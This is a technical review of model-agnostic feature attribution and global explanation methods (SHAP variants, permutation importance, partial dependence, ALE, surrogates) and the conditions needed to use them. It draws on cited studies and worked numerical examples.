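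The path-dependent version of TreeSHAP needs no reference data. When it reaches a split on a known feature, it follows the branch that the case would take. When the feature is unknown, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training cases that went that way. *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees* (2022) points out that this weighting assumes the feature at the split is independent of the others, which is often false.

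As a result, the attributions can depend on how the tree is arranged. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023) presents two trees that compute the same function but get different feature rankings from path-dependent TreeSHAP. It also shows that, in general, the method's attributions don't approach either the marginal or the conditional values, even with a lot of data.

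For example, suppose that of ten training cases, four have both features A and B, four have neither, one has only A and one has only B. Two trees each return 1 for cases with both features and 0 otherwise, but one tree splits on A first and the other splits on B first.

For a case with both features, the first tree's value is 0.8 when only A is known, because four of the five cases with A also have B. When only B is known, the value is 0.5, because the tree still splits the cases evenly on A. The resulting attributions are 0.45 for A and 0.15 for B, and the second tree reverses them. The marginal and conditional versions both give each feature 0.3 for either tree.

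Another version, interventional TreeSHAP, uses reference data and computes marginal values. Its results for a forest can be compared with KernelSHAP's results for a network if both use the same reference data. With the path-dependent version, a difference between the two sets of results could come from the method or from the order of the splits.

### What can an analyst infer from an attribution?

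A feature's attribution is the part of the gap between the starting value and the prediction that the feature receives under the chosen value function. This is easy to interpret in an additive model, where the marginal Shapley value is the feature's own term minus the average of that term.

Outside additive models, a positive attribution doesn't mean that increasing the feature would raise the score. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) gives the example f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The average prediction is 0. At x = 1, the score is 2, so the attribution is +2. But 2 is the highest possible score, so any change in x would lower it.

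A feature can also have an attribution of zero even though the model uses it. If the empty text had scored 0.6 instead of 0.4, "bad" would have lowered the score by 0.5 when restored first and raised it by 0.5 when restored second. Its Shapley value, the average of these two changes, would be zero, although deleting "bad" from "not bad" would still cut the score from 0.8 to 0.3.

A feature's Shapley values can average zero over many cases even when the model depends on that feature. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, constructed a function on ring-shaped data that clearly depends on a feature whose marginal Shapley value is zero at every point of the ring. The calculation also uses predictions for points off the ring, and they chose those predictions to cancel the feature's effect.

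They fix this by shuffling each column of the data separately before calculating and averaging the attributions. They proved that if a feature's Shapley value is zero throughout the larger set of inputs that shuffling can produce, the feature does not affect the function there, so an analyst can discard it. For KernelSHAP, they proved that if a feature's average attribution on the shuffled data is small, discarding the feature has only a small effect.

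Relevance also depends on the question. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) calls a feature relevant if it appears in at least one irreducible rule that explains the prediction. It proves that, for some true-or-false functions, irrelevant features get larger Shapley values than relevant ones. A ranking by Shapley value therefore can't be relied on to show which features appear in such rules. The result is weaker evidence against using Shapley values to divide credit, because the Shapley axioms don't involve rules.

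### The objections of Kumar and colleagues

Kumar and colleagues argued that both the conditional and the marginal value functions cause serious problems. With the conditional version, adding a redundant feature can change the explanation of effectively the same model. Suppose features A and B are independent coin flips, and a model returns 1 when both are heads and 0 otherwise. When both are heads, each feature gets 0.375. If the analyst adds an exact copy of B as a third feature, A gets 0.417, while B and its copy get 0.167 each. A now looks two and a half times as important as B, although the model's predictions haven't changed.

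One remedy uses causal knowledge. In *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019), Frye, Feige and Rowat give up symmetry and average only over chosen orders, such as those that put causes before their effects. If the analyst knows that B causes the third column and always adds that column last, the column gets zero and the other attributions return to 0.375. If the column only has to come after B, it still gets zero, but A stays at 0.417 and B at 0.333. Kumar and colleagues objected that the attributions then depend heavily on what the analyst already knows about the causes.

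The marginal version avoids crediting features that the model doesn't use, which its defenders consider its main advantage. But it relies on the model's predictions for impossible inputs. If a third feature is always the product of the first two, replacing its value at random almost always breaks that relationship. Such inputs never appear in the training data, yet the model's predictions for them affect the explanation. Kumar and colleagues cite work showing that someone can exploit this by building a model that discriminates on real inputs but not on the artificial ones, so that KernelSHAP makes it look fair.

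The shuffling method of Bhattacharjee and colleagues partly answers this objection. Because it deliberately examines the artificial cases, a value of zero can be trusted, but a large value on shuffled data may still reflect behaviour that never matters for real cases.

Correlated features also make attributions unstable across retraining. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports that the top-ranked feature changed with the random seed in 68% of 77 public datasets. It proves that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful to each trained model, stable across retraining and free of ties all at once. The imbalance between correlated features also depends on the type of model. It is unlimited for lasso regression but shrinks in random forests. The paper proposes averaging over an ensemble of models and accepting ties.

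Another objection concerns additivity, and it applies even when the features are independent. Suppose a model multiplies two independent features that both average zero. At x₁ = 10 and x₂ = 0.1, the prediction is 1 and each feature's Shapley value is 0.5. The equal split is a reasonable division of credit, because neither feature contributes anything without the other, but it is a poor guide to which feature to change. Raising x₂ by 1 adds 10 to the prediction, while raising x₁ by 1 adds only 0.1. Replacing additivity with consistency doesn't help, because it leads to the same formula.

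Kumar and colleagues also cite a user study in which many data scientists misunderstood SHAP output and trusted it too much. Another study they cite found no evidence that SHAP helped people judge whether predictions were correct. These results count against relying on SHAP to approve a model, but Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that many of their criticisms of how people use SHAP also apply to other explanation methods.

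### The impossibility theorems

The example with the maximum score could be a rare accident. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that such failures are available for every case and feature, given three premises:

- The method is complete, meaning that its attributions add up to the prediction minus the average prediction on the reference data.
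- The method is linear, meaning that if a model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the attribution its own function would get alone.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the case with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere, and some of the reference data lie outside the neighbourhood of interest.

SHAP satisfies the first two premises, as does Integrated Gradients. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy the requirement on the model class.

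Their central result is that, for any behaviour near the case and any attribution, some model in the class has both. An example with one feature shows why. Let the case be x = 0 and the reference point x = 1, so that completeness fixes the attribution at f(0) − f(1). One model falls steadily from 0 to −1. Another rises from 0 to 0.1 at x = 0.1 and then falls to −1. Both get an attribution of 1, but a small increase in x lowers the first model's score and raises the second's. With more features, the same argument uses linearity and applies to models that ignore all but one feature.

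Therefore, no test based only on the attribution can reliably tell whether increasing a feature raises the score. Any such test's lowest success rate among models where the answer is yes, plus its lowest success rate among models where the answer is no, is at most 100%, a total that a coin toss also achieves. The same limit applies to tests of whether the score responds to the feature at all.

This is a worst-case result, and attributions might be more reliable for models trained on real data. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether attributions predicted the effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but not on images. The tests covered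 only small changes, which favours local methods, so they don't show that SHAP is useless for dividing a prediction among features.

The theorems don't apply in several cases. For a linear model, the attribution shows the direction of the effect. For a small enough change in a smooth model, the gradient is reliable. An analyst can also test a feature's effect directly by changing the feature and getting new predictions. If the score can't change faster than a known rate L, n random queries within a range δ detect an effect of size ε with probability at least 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ. With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, this lower bound is about 92% for five queries on one feature. For ten features changing together, Bilodeau and colleagues put the number of queries at roughly 20,000.

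*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single features can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features. It proposes scoring groups of features instead, and proves that grouped attributions can represent those functions.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, asked how simple a model must be for its attributions to be informative. They call an explanation informative if it can rule out some pattern of predictions on other cases that the original prediction alone leaves open. Marginal SHAP values are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. The values for a case depend only on the average prediction and on predictions for inputs that share at least one feature value with that case. A deep enough tree can therefore fit any finite set of other cases using tiny regions that avoid those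 inputs. The values become informative if the user knows a limit on the tree's depth, because that also limits the number of regions.

An attribution counts as informative if it rules out even one pattern, which is a low standard. But these results mean that the same attribution can support different conclusions about different models. If a linear model and a large neural network both give income an attribution of +0.2 for an applicant with above-average income, the analyst can conclude that a higher income would raise the linear model's score. To find out whether it would raise the network's score, the analyst would have to change the income and query the network again.

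## How can the behaviour of a whole model be summarised from its predictions?

Changing one applicant's income and querying the network again shows how income affects the prediction for that applicant only. Repeating the test for many applicants and incomes leads to a global explanation, which describes the model as a whole. Some global techniques measure how much a model's accuracy depends on a feature, some plot how the predictions change with the feature, and others approximate the whole model with a simpler one. The examples below use models that predict the prices of flats from features such as floor area and number of rooms.

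### Permutation importance

Permutation importance, the growth in a model's error after an analyst shuffles one column, goes back to Leo Breiman's work on random forests in 2001. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define it for any model using two average errors:

e_orig = E[ L(Y, f(X)) ]

e_switch = E[ L(Y, f(X̃ⱼ, X₋ⱼ)) ]

Here L is the error of one prediction, Y is the true outcome, X₋ⱼ is all the features except feature j, and X̃ⱼ is a value of feature j taken from a different, randomly chosen case. Importance can be measured as the difference e_switch − e_orig or the ratio e_switch / e_orig. A difference of 0 or a ratio of 1 means the model's accuracy doesn't depend on the feature.

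The two forms can disagree about which of two models relies more on a feature. Suppose shuffling floor area has these effects on average error, in thousands of euros:

| Model | Original error | Error after shuffling | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 10 | 30 | 20 | 3 |
| Linear model | 40 | 80 | 40 | 2 |

The linear model relies more on floor area than the forest does when reliance is measured by the difference in error, but less when it is measured by the ratio. The difference measures the accuracy lost, while the ratio compares the new error with the model's original error, e_orig. Within one model, both forms rank the features in the same order because e_orig is the same for every feature. The choice therefore matters only when comparing models, and reporting both errors lets readers calculate either form.

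Each shuffle is random, so the result varies from one shuffle to the next. *xplainfi* (2026), which describes a software package for importance methods, recommends repeating the shuffle. Fisher and colleagues' main estimate removes this variation by averaging over every pairing of one case's floor area with another case's remaining columns.

### Partial dependence and individual curves

Permutation importance doesn't show whether a larger floor area raises or lowers the predicted price. A partial dependence curve shows what the average prediction would be if every case had the same value x of the feature:

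PD(x) = (1/n) Σ f(x, uᵢ)

The sum is over the n cases in the data, and uᵢ is case i's values of all the other features. To find the curve's height at 60 m², the analyst sets every flat's floor area to 60, leaves the other columns unchanged and averages the predictions.

A partial dependence curve averages predictions over the data, so it can hide opposite effects. Suppose an extra room raises the predicted price of large apartments by 20,000 euros and lowers that of small apartments by the same amount. If the data contain equal numbers of each, the curve for the number of rooms is horizontal, as it would be for a model that ignores rooms.

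*Peeking Inside the Black Box* (2013) proposes drawing a separate curve for each case, called an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve:

ICEᵢ(x) = f(x, uᵢ)

This curve shows how the prediction for case i would change if only that feature changed. Partial dependence is the average of these curves. In the example, half of the ICE curves rise and half fall, which distinguishes the model from one that ignores rooms. The paper suggests using such plots to compare models produced by different learning algorithms.

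ICE curves are easier to compare after centring, which means shifting them vertically to remove differences in their overall level. *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation* (Heiß, Bögel and colleagues, 2026) shows that when each curve is centred on its own average, any remaining spread between the curves comes from interactions between the feature and others in the model.

### Impossible flats

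Large flats usually have more rooms. Shuffling one of the two columns breaks this relationship:

| Floor area | Actual rooms | Rooms after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m² | 1 | 7 |
| 60 m² | 2 | 4 |
| 100 m² | 4 | 1 |
| 180 m² | 7 | 2 |

A 30 m² flat with seven rooms would have about 4 m² per room. No such flat appears in the training data, so the model has to extrapolate, and its error there is weak evidence of how it prices real flats. Partial dependence has the same problem, because it sets every flat's floor area to 30 m², including that of the flat with seven rooms.

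Hooker, Mentch and Zhou studied the consequences in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019). They simulated an outcome that was a weighted sum of ten features plus noise, so the correct weights were known. When two features with equal weights had a correlation of 0.9, both ranked too high in random forests and neural networks, but not in plain linear models.

They explained the error with a simpler simulation, in which x₂ was correlated with x₁ but only x₁ affected the outcome. Where there are no data, a tree predicts from the nearest cases that its splits group together, and those cases may be close in x₂ rather than x₁. The forest's predictions therefore changed with x₂. A hundred neural networks trained on such data agreed where there were cases but diverged elsewhere, and these fluctuations made features look more important. The same impossible flat can therefore distort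 the importance scores of a forest and a network for unrelated reasons.

Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, repeated the ten-feature test and found inflated importance only for the forest. Their network behaved like the linear model. The pattern was different on the Boston Housing data, a standard set of 506 records of house values, where they measured importance as the increase in squared error. For a linear regression with interaction terms, shuffling a zoning variable increased the error by about 220. The variance of the house values was only 84, so the shuffled predictions were much worse than predicting the average value for every house. When the researchers restricted the shuffle to plausible values, the importance fell to 0.72.

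The forest was much less affected. One likely reason is that a regression forest averages outcomes from its training data, so its predictions can't fall outside the range of those outcomes, whereas a product of two features can become very large. Comparing these two models by ordinary shuffling would mainly show how they extrapolate.

Marginal Shapley values, which also combine values from different cases, had the same problem. In thousands of dollars, the regression predicted a value of 6.0 for one house, but the attribution for its property-tax rate was 448.

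### Shuffling among similar cases

Conditional permutation importance avoids most impossible inputs by drawing a feature's new value from cases that are similar in the other features. A 30 m² flat would get its number of rooms from other flats of about 30 m². This makes the measure narrower: it captures how much the model's accuracy depends on information in the room count that the other features don't provide.

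A disadvantage of conditional importance is that it gives correlated features lower scores. Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, calculate the effect for a linear model whose features have equal variance. If two features have correlation ρ, the conditional importance of each is proportional to its squared weight times (1 − ρ²). At ρ = 0.9, a feature with a weight of 1 scores 0.19 on this scale. An uncorrelated feature with a weight of 0.5 scores 0.25 and ranks higher, although a one-unit change in it changes the prediction half as much.

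Hooker and colleagues nevertheless recommend conditional shuffling or retraining, while Zhu and Apley consider the understatement just as serious as the extrapolation. The better choice depends on the question being asked. Someone deciding whether to keep collecting room counts needs to know how much they improve predictions when floor area is already known, so a low score is useful. Someone who wants to know how strongly the model responds to room counts could wrongly conclude from the same score that the model hardly uses them.

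This ambiguity also affects attempts to diagnose extrapolation. *TRIP* (2025), which proposes a statistical test for extrapolation, reports simulations in which correlated features received much higher importance scores with ordinary shuffling than with conditional shuffling, and interprets this gap as a sign of inflated importance. But Zhu and Apley's formula produces a gap even for a linear model that extrapolates perfectly, so the gap alone is not enough to establish that extrapolation is the cause.

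Conditional shuffling also requires an estimate of how each feature depends on the others, and the result can vary with the estimation method. In the Boston regression, the first way of generating plausible values reduced the zoning variable's importance to 0.72, but a second reduced it only to 54.

Retraining avoids the need for such an estimate. The analyst removes or shuffles the column, trains a new model and compares its error with the original's. In Hooker and colleagues' simulations, retraining and conditional shuffling ranked the features in the same order. They also applied retraining to a forest that predicted hourly bicycle rentals. Temperature looked important under the forest's default shuffling but quite unimportant after retraining, presumably because other columns could replace it. Fisher and colleagues object that retraining, because it compares two models, measures how well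 the training algorithm can do without the feature rather than how much either model relies on it.

### Accumulated local effects

One way to draw a curve without impossible flats is to average the predictions for real flats of each size. But that curve would rise partly because larger flats have more rooms. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, proposed accumulated local effects (ALE), which separate the two influences by averaging small changes in predictions:

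1. Divide the feature's range into intervals with roughly equal numbers of cases.
2. For each case in an interval, get one prediction with the feature at the interval's upper edge and one with it at the lower edge. Leave the other features unchanged.
3. Subtract the lower-edge prediction from the upper-edge prediction, and average these differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from the lowest interval to the one containing x, then shift the curve so that its average over the data is zero.

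In symbols:

ALE(x) = Σ over k ≤ k(x) of (1/nₖ) Σ over i in interval k of [ f(zₖ, uᵢ) − f(zₖ₋₁, uᵢ) ] − c

Interval k runs from zₖ₋₁ to zₖ and contains nₖ cases, k(x) is the interval containing x, and c is the centring constant. For a 90 m² flat, the model might make predictions with the area set to 80 and 100 m², but never to 30 m². The curve shows how predictions change, on average, when the feature changes slightly for cases whose values are already near x.

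The subtraction removes the other features' separate effects. For the model x₁ + x₂², the difference across an interval is (zₖ + x₂²) − (zₖ₋₁ + x₂²) = zₖ − zₖ₋₁, whatever the value of x₂. Apley tested the method on 200 cases in which x₁ and x₂ were nearly equal and the outcome was x₁ + x₂². For a regression tree, the partial dependence curve was far too high at small values of x₁, because it included combinations of small x₁ and large x₂ that never occurred in the data. The ALE curve was close to the true line. Apley then added noise to the outcome and trained neural networks on 50 simulated datasets. The ALE curves were close to the truth every time, while many of the partial dependence curves were too inaccurate to be useful.

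*Accumulated Aggregated D-Optimal Designs for Estimating Main Effects in Black-Box Models* (2025) points out that ALE and partial dependence estimate the same curve for additive models, even when the features are correlated. A large gap between the two curves therefore suggests that the model contains interactions, unless estimation error explains it.

When features interact, an ALE curve is harder to interpret because it also reflects correlations in the data. Apley's example is the model x₁x₂, where both features have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ. Partial dependence for x₁ is zero everywhere, while ALE gives ρ(x₁² − 1)/2. If ρ is positive, this curve is U-shaped, because x₂ tends to be negative when x₁ is low and positive when x₁ is high, so raising x₁ first lowers the product and then raises it. In a dataset with a negative correlation, the same model would produce an upside-down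 U. Apley considers it unclear whether either curve is meaningful on its own, and recommends examining the two features together.

ALE also cannot show curves for individual cases, because each interval uses different cases. It needs plenty of data because each average uses only the cases in its interval. Heiß and colleagues found ALE particularly sensitive to sample size.

### Global surrogates

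A global surrogate is a readable model that an analyst trains to reproduce a complex model's predictions, rather than the true outcomes. For example, the analyst could query a network for the prices of 10,000 real flats, train a small decision tree on the answers, and read the tree's rules as an approximate description of the network. A common check, on flats held back from the tree's training, is

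R² = 1 − Σ (f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ))² / Σ (f(xᵢ) − f̄)²

where f is the network, g is the tree and f̄ is the network's average prediction. An R² of 0.6 means that the tree fails to reproduce 40% of the variation in the network's predictions.

Hooker and colleagues favour additive surrogates, which have one curve per feature and can be fitted without impossible inputs. But a surrogate can be accurate and still use the wrong feature. If floor area and the number of rooms rise together, a surrogate tree can split on rooms even though the network uses only floor area. Zhu and Apley object that any surrogate explanation depends on how the analyst fits the extra model. Two models that predict the same prices for all the available flats would also get the same surrogate, even if they would price an unusual flat very differently.

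### From the model to the data

A correct summary of a model can be wrong about the process that produced the data. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that predicts x₁ − x₂, where the two features are always equal and the outcome is unrelated to either. All three variables have variance 1. The model always predicts 0 on unshuffled data, so its average squared error is 1. Shuffling x₁ raises the error from 1 to 3, which gives x₁ an importance of 2. The model's accuracy depends on x₁ cancelling x₂, but x₁ contains no information about the outcome.

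A feature with zero importance may still be related to the outcome. The model may have failed to learn the relationship, or learning it may not have reduced the training error. For example, if a feature affects only how widely outcomes vary and not their average, the best model for minimizing squared error ignores it. Fisher and colleagues add that another model with nearly the same accuracy may rely on different features.

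A feature can be related to the outcome in several ways. Suppose the outcome is 1 when two independent coin flips differ and 0 when they match. Neither flip alone provides any information about the outcome, but the two together determine it. Ewald and colleagues therefore ask separately whether a feature is informative by itself, when all the other features are known, and when a chosen group of them is known. Each question needs its own importance score. *Null importance* (2026) similarly argues that importance methods may disagree because they measure different things, rather than because any of them is wrong.

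Heiß and colleagues divide the error of an estimated effect curve, measured against the true effect, into the bias and variance of the trained model and the bias and variance from estimating the curve with limited data. In their simulations, drawing curves from training data or held-out data made little difference, apart from the advantage of having more cases. Using more cases to draw the curve can't correct bias in the model itself.

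Causal claims need still more evidence. Zhu and Apley give the example of a regression that predicts scurvy in sailors from how much citrus they consume. Citrus would rightly appear important to the model, but boiling degrades vitamin C, so boiled citrus juice did not prevent the disease. No summary of the model's predictions could show this, because the data had no column for vitamin C.

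## What must be in place before these techniques can be used?

Software for these techniques will usually draw a plausible chart even when the conditions for using them don't hold. Molnar, König and colleagues (2020) warned in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* that nothing in the output shows that something is wrong. The analyst therefore has to check the conditions beforehand.

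The analyst also has to decide what question the explanation should answer before choosing a technique. Molnar and colleagues trained boosted trees on a small dataset whose 20 features had nothing to do with the outcome. Average SHAP values showed that the model used many of the features, while permutation importance on test data showed that all of them were irrelevant. Both results were right, because the model was using noise that didn't help it predict.

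The techniques need different outputs and different supporting data:

| Technique | Output needed | Supporting data |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Numerical score | Column statistics for tables, none for text |
| Marginal Shapley values | Numerical score | Reference cases |
| Occlusion, RISE | Numerical score | A fill colour |
| Anchors | Class label | Replacement values, such as real cases for a table |
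| Counterfactuals | Class label, though a score guides the search | Typical variation of each feature |
| Permutation importance | Score or label | Cases with true outcomes |
| Partial dependence, ICE, ALE | Numerical score | Cases covering the feature's range |
| Global surrogate | Score or label | Realistic inputs |

### A fixed model that accepts repeated queries

Every technique compares predictions, so the predictions must all come from the same version of the model. Suppose a provider updates the "not bad" classifier halfway through an analysis, raising every score by 0.2. Shapley values depend only on differences between scores, so either version alone gives "not" 0.3 and "bad" 0.1. But if the analyst queries "not bad" and "not" before the update, and "bad" and the empty text after it, the recorded scores are 0.8, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.6. Both words then get 0.1, which is the wrong value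 for "not" in either version.

An analyst with a saved copy of the model can avoid this problem. It is harder to rule out for a model behind an API, an online interface through which programs send requests. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists ways a deployed language model can change, including further training, lower-precision weights and a new system prompt (standing instructions added to each request). Many providers offer endpoints that are supposed to keep serving one version, but according to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), users have no practical way to verify this. It mentions three incidents in 2025 in which users of the platform X got a version of the chatbot Grok with a modified system prompt.

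Tests for such changes are improving. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) describes a test that distinguished 42 language model versions with over 95% accuracy using eight queries, but it also cites a finding that tests that use only outputs do not reliably detect subtle substitutions. More recently, *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) detected a 10% substitution rate with a few hundred requests, and its test met its false-alarm criterion on all 26 honest endpoints tested.

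An easier precaution is to send the altered inputs in random order and repeat a few of them throughout the analysis. In the example, a second query for "not bad" after the update would have returned 1.0 instead of 0.8.

### A numerical score

Suppose the "not bad" classifier returned only a label, "positive" for scores above 0.5 and "negative" otherwise. The full text would be positive and the three altered texts negative. Counting positive as 1 and negative as 0 gives each word a Shapley value of 0.5. From the labels alone, an analyst could not tell that "not" gets three times as much credit as "bad" when the scores are used, or that "bad" alone scores lower than the empty text.

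A label can also hide a large effect or exaggerate a small one. If deleting a word lowers a score from 0.98 to 0.55, the label doesn't change, so the word appears to have no effect. Deleting another word might lower a score only from 0.51 to 0.49 but still change the label.

According to LIME's documentation, explaining a classifier requires a function that returns a probability for every class. Anchors needs only predicted labels, because it checks only whether the prediction stays the same. Averaging labels over many cases also recovers some information, since a partial dependence curve drawn from labels shows the share of cases the model would classify as positive at each value of the feature.

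Some language model APIs return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gives to possible next tokens (words or word pieces). *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* found that 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers, returned them on request. For other endpoints, an analyst can ask for a one-word label many times and count how often each label appears, provided the model chooses its answers at random. If the true probability is 50%, an estimate from 100 answers has a standard error of 5 percentage points. If the answers are free text, the analyst must also convert each one into a number.

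### Repeatable outputs, or enough repeats

A language model normally picks each token at random, according to the probabilities it has calculated. At a setting called temperature zero, it picks the most probable token every time, but the output can still vary. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a test in which the open-weight model Qwen3-8B answered one prompt at temperature zero, first alone and then with the server processing several copies of the prompt together. With eight copies, the answer differed from the original from the 58th token onward. With 32 or 128 copies, it matched.

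*The Token Not Taken* (2026) attributes much of this variation to the way servers group requests into batches. Batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and therefore the rounding errors. Engineers can prevent this, but most API users don't have that option. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes how the company Thinking Machines Lab got 1,000 identical runs from Qwen3-8B, which reduced the server's throughput by about 61.5%.

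The variation is largest for uncertain predictions. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that it was negligible for token probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8. Explanations of borderline cases therefore need repeated queries the most.

The number of repeats needed depends on the size of the effects. If each score for "not bad" and its altered versions contains independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, each word's Shapley value has noise of the same size. The value for "bad", which should be 0.1, will then be negative about one time in six. Averaging 25 responses for each text reduces the noise to 0.02, which makes a wrong sign very unlikely.

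The analyst's sampling of reference cases adds noise even if the model is repeatable. *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) explains a model's prediction that people would rent 210 bicycles in a certain hour. With 100 reference cases, the hour of the day had an attribution of −10, with a 95% confidence interval of −36 to 15. With the full test set, the interval was 0.0 to 5.1. The standard KernelSHAP software warned users who supplied more than 100 reference cases, so an analyst who followed the warning could easily have reported the wrong sign.

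Testing many features makes false findings more likely. Molnar and colleagues calculate that if 50 features are all unimportant and an analyst tests each at the 5% level, there is a 92% chance that at least one will look important. Dividing the 5% by the number of tests corrects for this, but makes real effects easier to miss.

Repeating the explanation measures uncertainty about one trained model. To study how a feature relates to the outcome, Molnar and colleagues recommend also retraining the model several times. In their example, a random forest trained on 100 cases produced a misleading partial dependence curve for a feature that had no effect on the outcome.

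### Features that people understand and can change separately

LIME can explain a text classifier's predictions in terms of words, whatever numbers the classifier uses internally, because it keeps a mapping from each combination of present and absent words back to a text. Without such a mapping, the analyst can't test how the features in the explanation affect the model's predictions.

The mapping affects what the explanation can show. By default, LIME removes every occurrence of a word at once, so the two uses of "not" in "not bad, not good" share one weight. Another setting gives each occurrence its own weight and replaces deleted words with a placeholder. The documentation recommends this setting only for classifiers that use word order.

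One fact may take up several columns of a table. A lender might record housing in three columns, "owns", "rents" and "other", with a 1 in one of them and 0 in the rest. Changing one column at a time produces applicants who both own and rent, or who have no housing status. The analyst should change all three columns together and report one result for housing.

Grouping also helps when there are too many features to read, provided people can say what each group means. LIME's explainer for time series treats every measurement at every time step as a separate feature, so ten quantities measured hourly for a day become 240 features. Molnar and colleagues cite a study that predicted personality from 1,821 features of smartphone use. The researchers grouped these into categories such as music and app use, and found that app use and overall phone use together were usually enough for the prediction.

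Even a recognizable feature can be too coarse. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (Galinkin, 2022) notes that a doctor can't tell from a highlighted region of a medical scan which details in that region the model used.

Changing features separately also assumes that they can vary separately. If they can't, the model has to extrapolate. A linear correlation near zero doesn't show that features are independent. For example, if x is spread evenly between −1 and 1, its linear correlation with x² is zero, although x completely determines x². Molnar and colleagues advise using at least one measure that also detects nonlinear dependence.

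### Reference data that fit the question

Merrick and Taly trained boosted trees on data from the lender Lending Club to predict whether borrowers would default. The model gave one high-income applicant a risk score of 0.28, which was too high for acceptance. They calculated Shapley values for this prediction twice, first with all applicants as the reference data and then with only accepted applicants.

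| Reference data | Average score | Recently opened accounts | Address | Debt-to-income ratio | Credit score | Income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Accepted applicants | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The model, the applicant and the score are the same in both rows. The debt ratio, credit score and income seem not to matter when the applicant is compared with all applicants, but they account for about 30% of the difference when the applicant is compared with accepted applicants. The first comparison explains why this applicant looked riskier than average, and the second explains why the lender refused this applicant but accepted others. Someone who has been refused a loan is more likely to want the second explanation.

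This can happen even in a linear model, where a feature's contribution is proportional to its distance from the reference average. If an applicant's debt ratio equals the average for all applicants but exceeds the average for accepted ones, its contribution is zero in the first comparison and positive in the second.

US credit rules allow both kinds of comparison. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official guidance, *Comment for 1002.9*, says that lenders who use a scoring system and must give reasons for refusing credit may select the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below average. The average can be for all applicants or only for those at or just above the pass mark. Two lenders could therefore give different reasons for the same score and both follow the rule. The reasons must relate to factors the system actually scored, which is an argument against conditional Shapley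 values here, since they can attribute importance to a feature the model never uses.

Reference data can also make two equally necessary features seem unequally important. Merrick and Taly describe a model that recommends job applicants only if they are male and good at lifting. In their reference data, 90% of people are male and 50% are male and good at lifting. For a man who lifts well, KernelSHAP gives 0.05 to being male and 0.45 to lifting, because being male is common in the data. Someone checking the model for discrimination could wrongly conclude that sex hardly matters.

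Artificial reference data can produce more misleading attributions than real data. For a model predicting whether a person earned more than $50,000, Merrick and Taly drew reference values evenly from each feature's whole range. In one person's explanation, capital gains got an attribution of −0.79, compared with −0.03 when they used real people as the reference. That person had no capital gains, like over 90% of the people in the dataset, but almost every artificial reference case had some.

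Even with suitable reference data, averaging attributions can hide a feature's effect. In the bicycle example, the hour of the day had an average attribution of only 3 rentals. But in over 60% of comparisons with a single reference case, it had the largest attribution of any feature, sometimes positive and sometimes negative. Merrick and Taly recommend looking at the spread of attributions before relying on the average.

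*Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that this dependence on reference data is a fault only if researchers don't report which data they used, or present one choice as the only correct one. This is reasonable, because explanations that use different reference data answer different questions.

### Sensible responses to altered inputs

Most of these techniques query the model on inputs that are not in the collected data, and erratic responses to them distort the explanation, as in the example of the impossible flats.

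Unrealistic values can appear even if the features are independent. Suppose one applicant earns €5 million and all the others earn less than €100,000. If the analyst draws a partial dependence curve from 20 evenly spaced incomes between zero and €5 million, 18 of them fall where there are no applicants. Molnar and colleagues recommend using quantiles or randomly chosen real values instead, which keeps most of the points where the data are.

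More generally, a model can behave differently on artificial inputs than on real ones, so a clean explanation does not prove clean behaviour.

Conclusions about the data also require a model that predicts well on new cases. Molnar and colleagues fitted three models to simulated data with curved and interacting effects. The linear model was too simple, and the random forest fitted noise in its training data. A support vector machine had low error on both training and test data, and its partial dependence curves came closest to the true ones.

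### What the techniques do not require

None of the black-box techniques needs gradients, weights or activations. In some cases, the main drawback of working without gradients is that it takes longer. For example, Galinkin cites a comparison between a version of LIME for continuous data and SmoothGrad, which averages a network's gradients over noisy copies of an input. The two methods give the same explanation on average if they use the same random noise.

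The original training data aren't always necessary. LIME's text explainer doesn't require them. Its explainer for tables does, but mainly to calculate each column's average, spread and category frequencies, so a similar sample could work instead. A researcher without a lender's training records could use recent loan applications, as long as they disclose this in the report.

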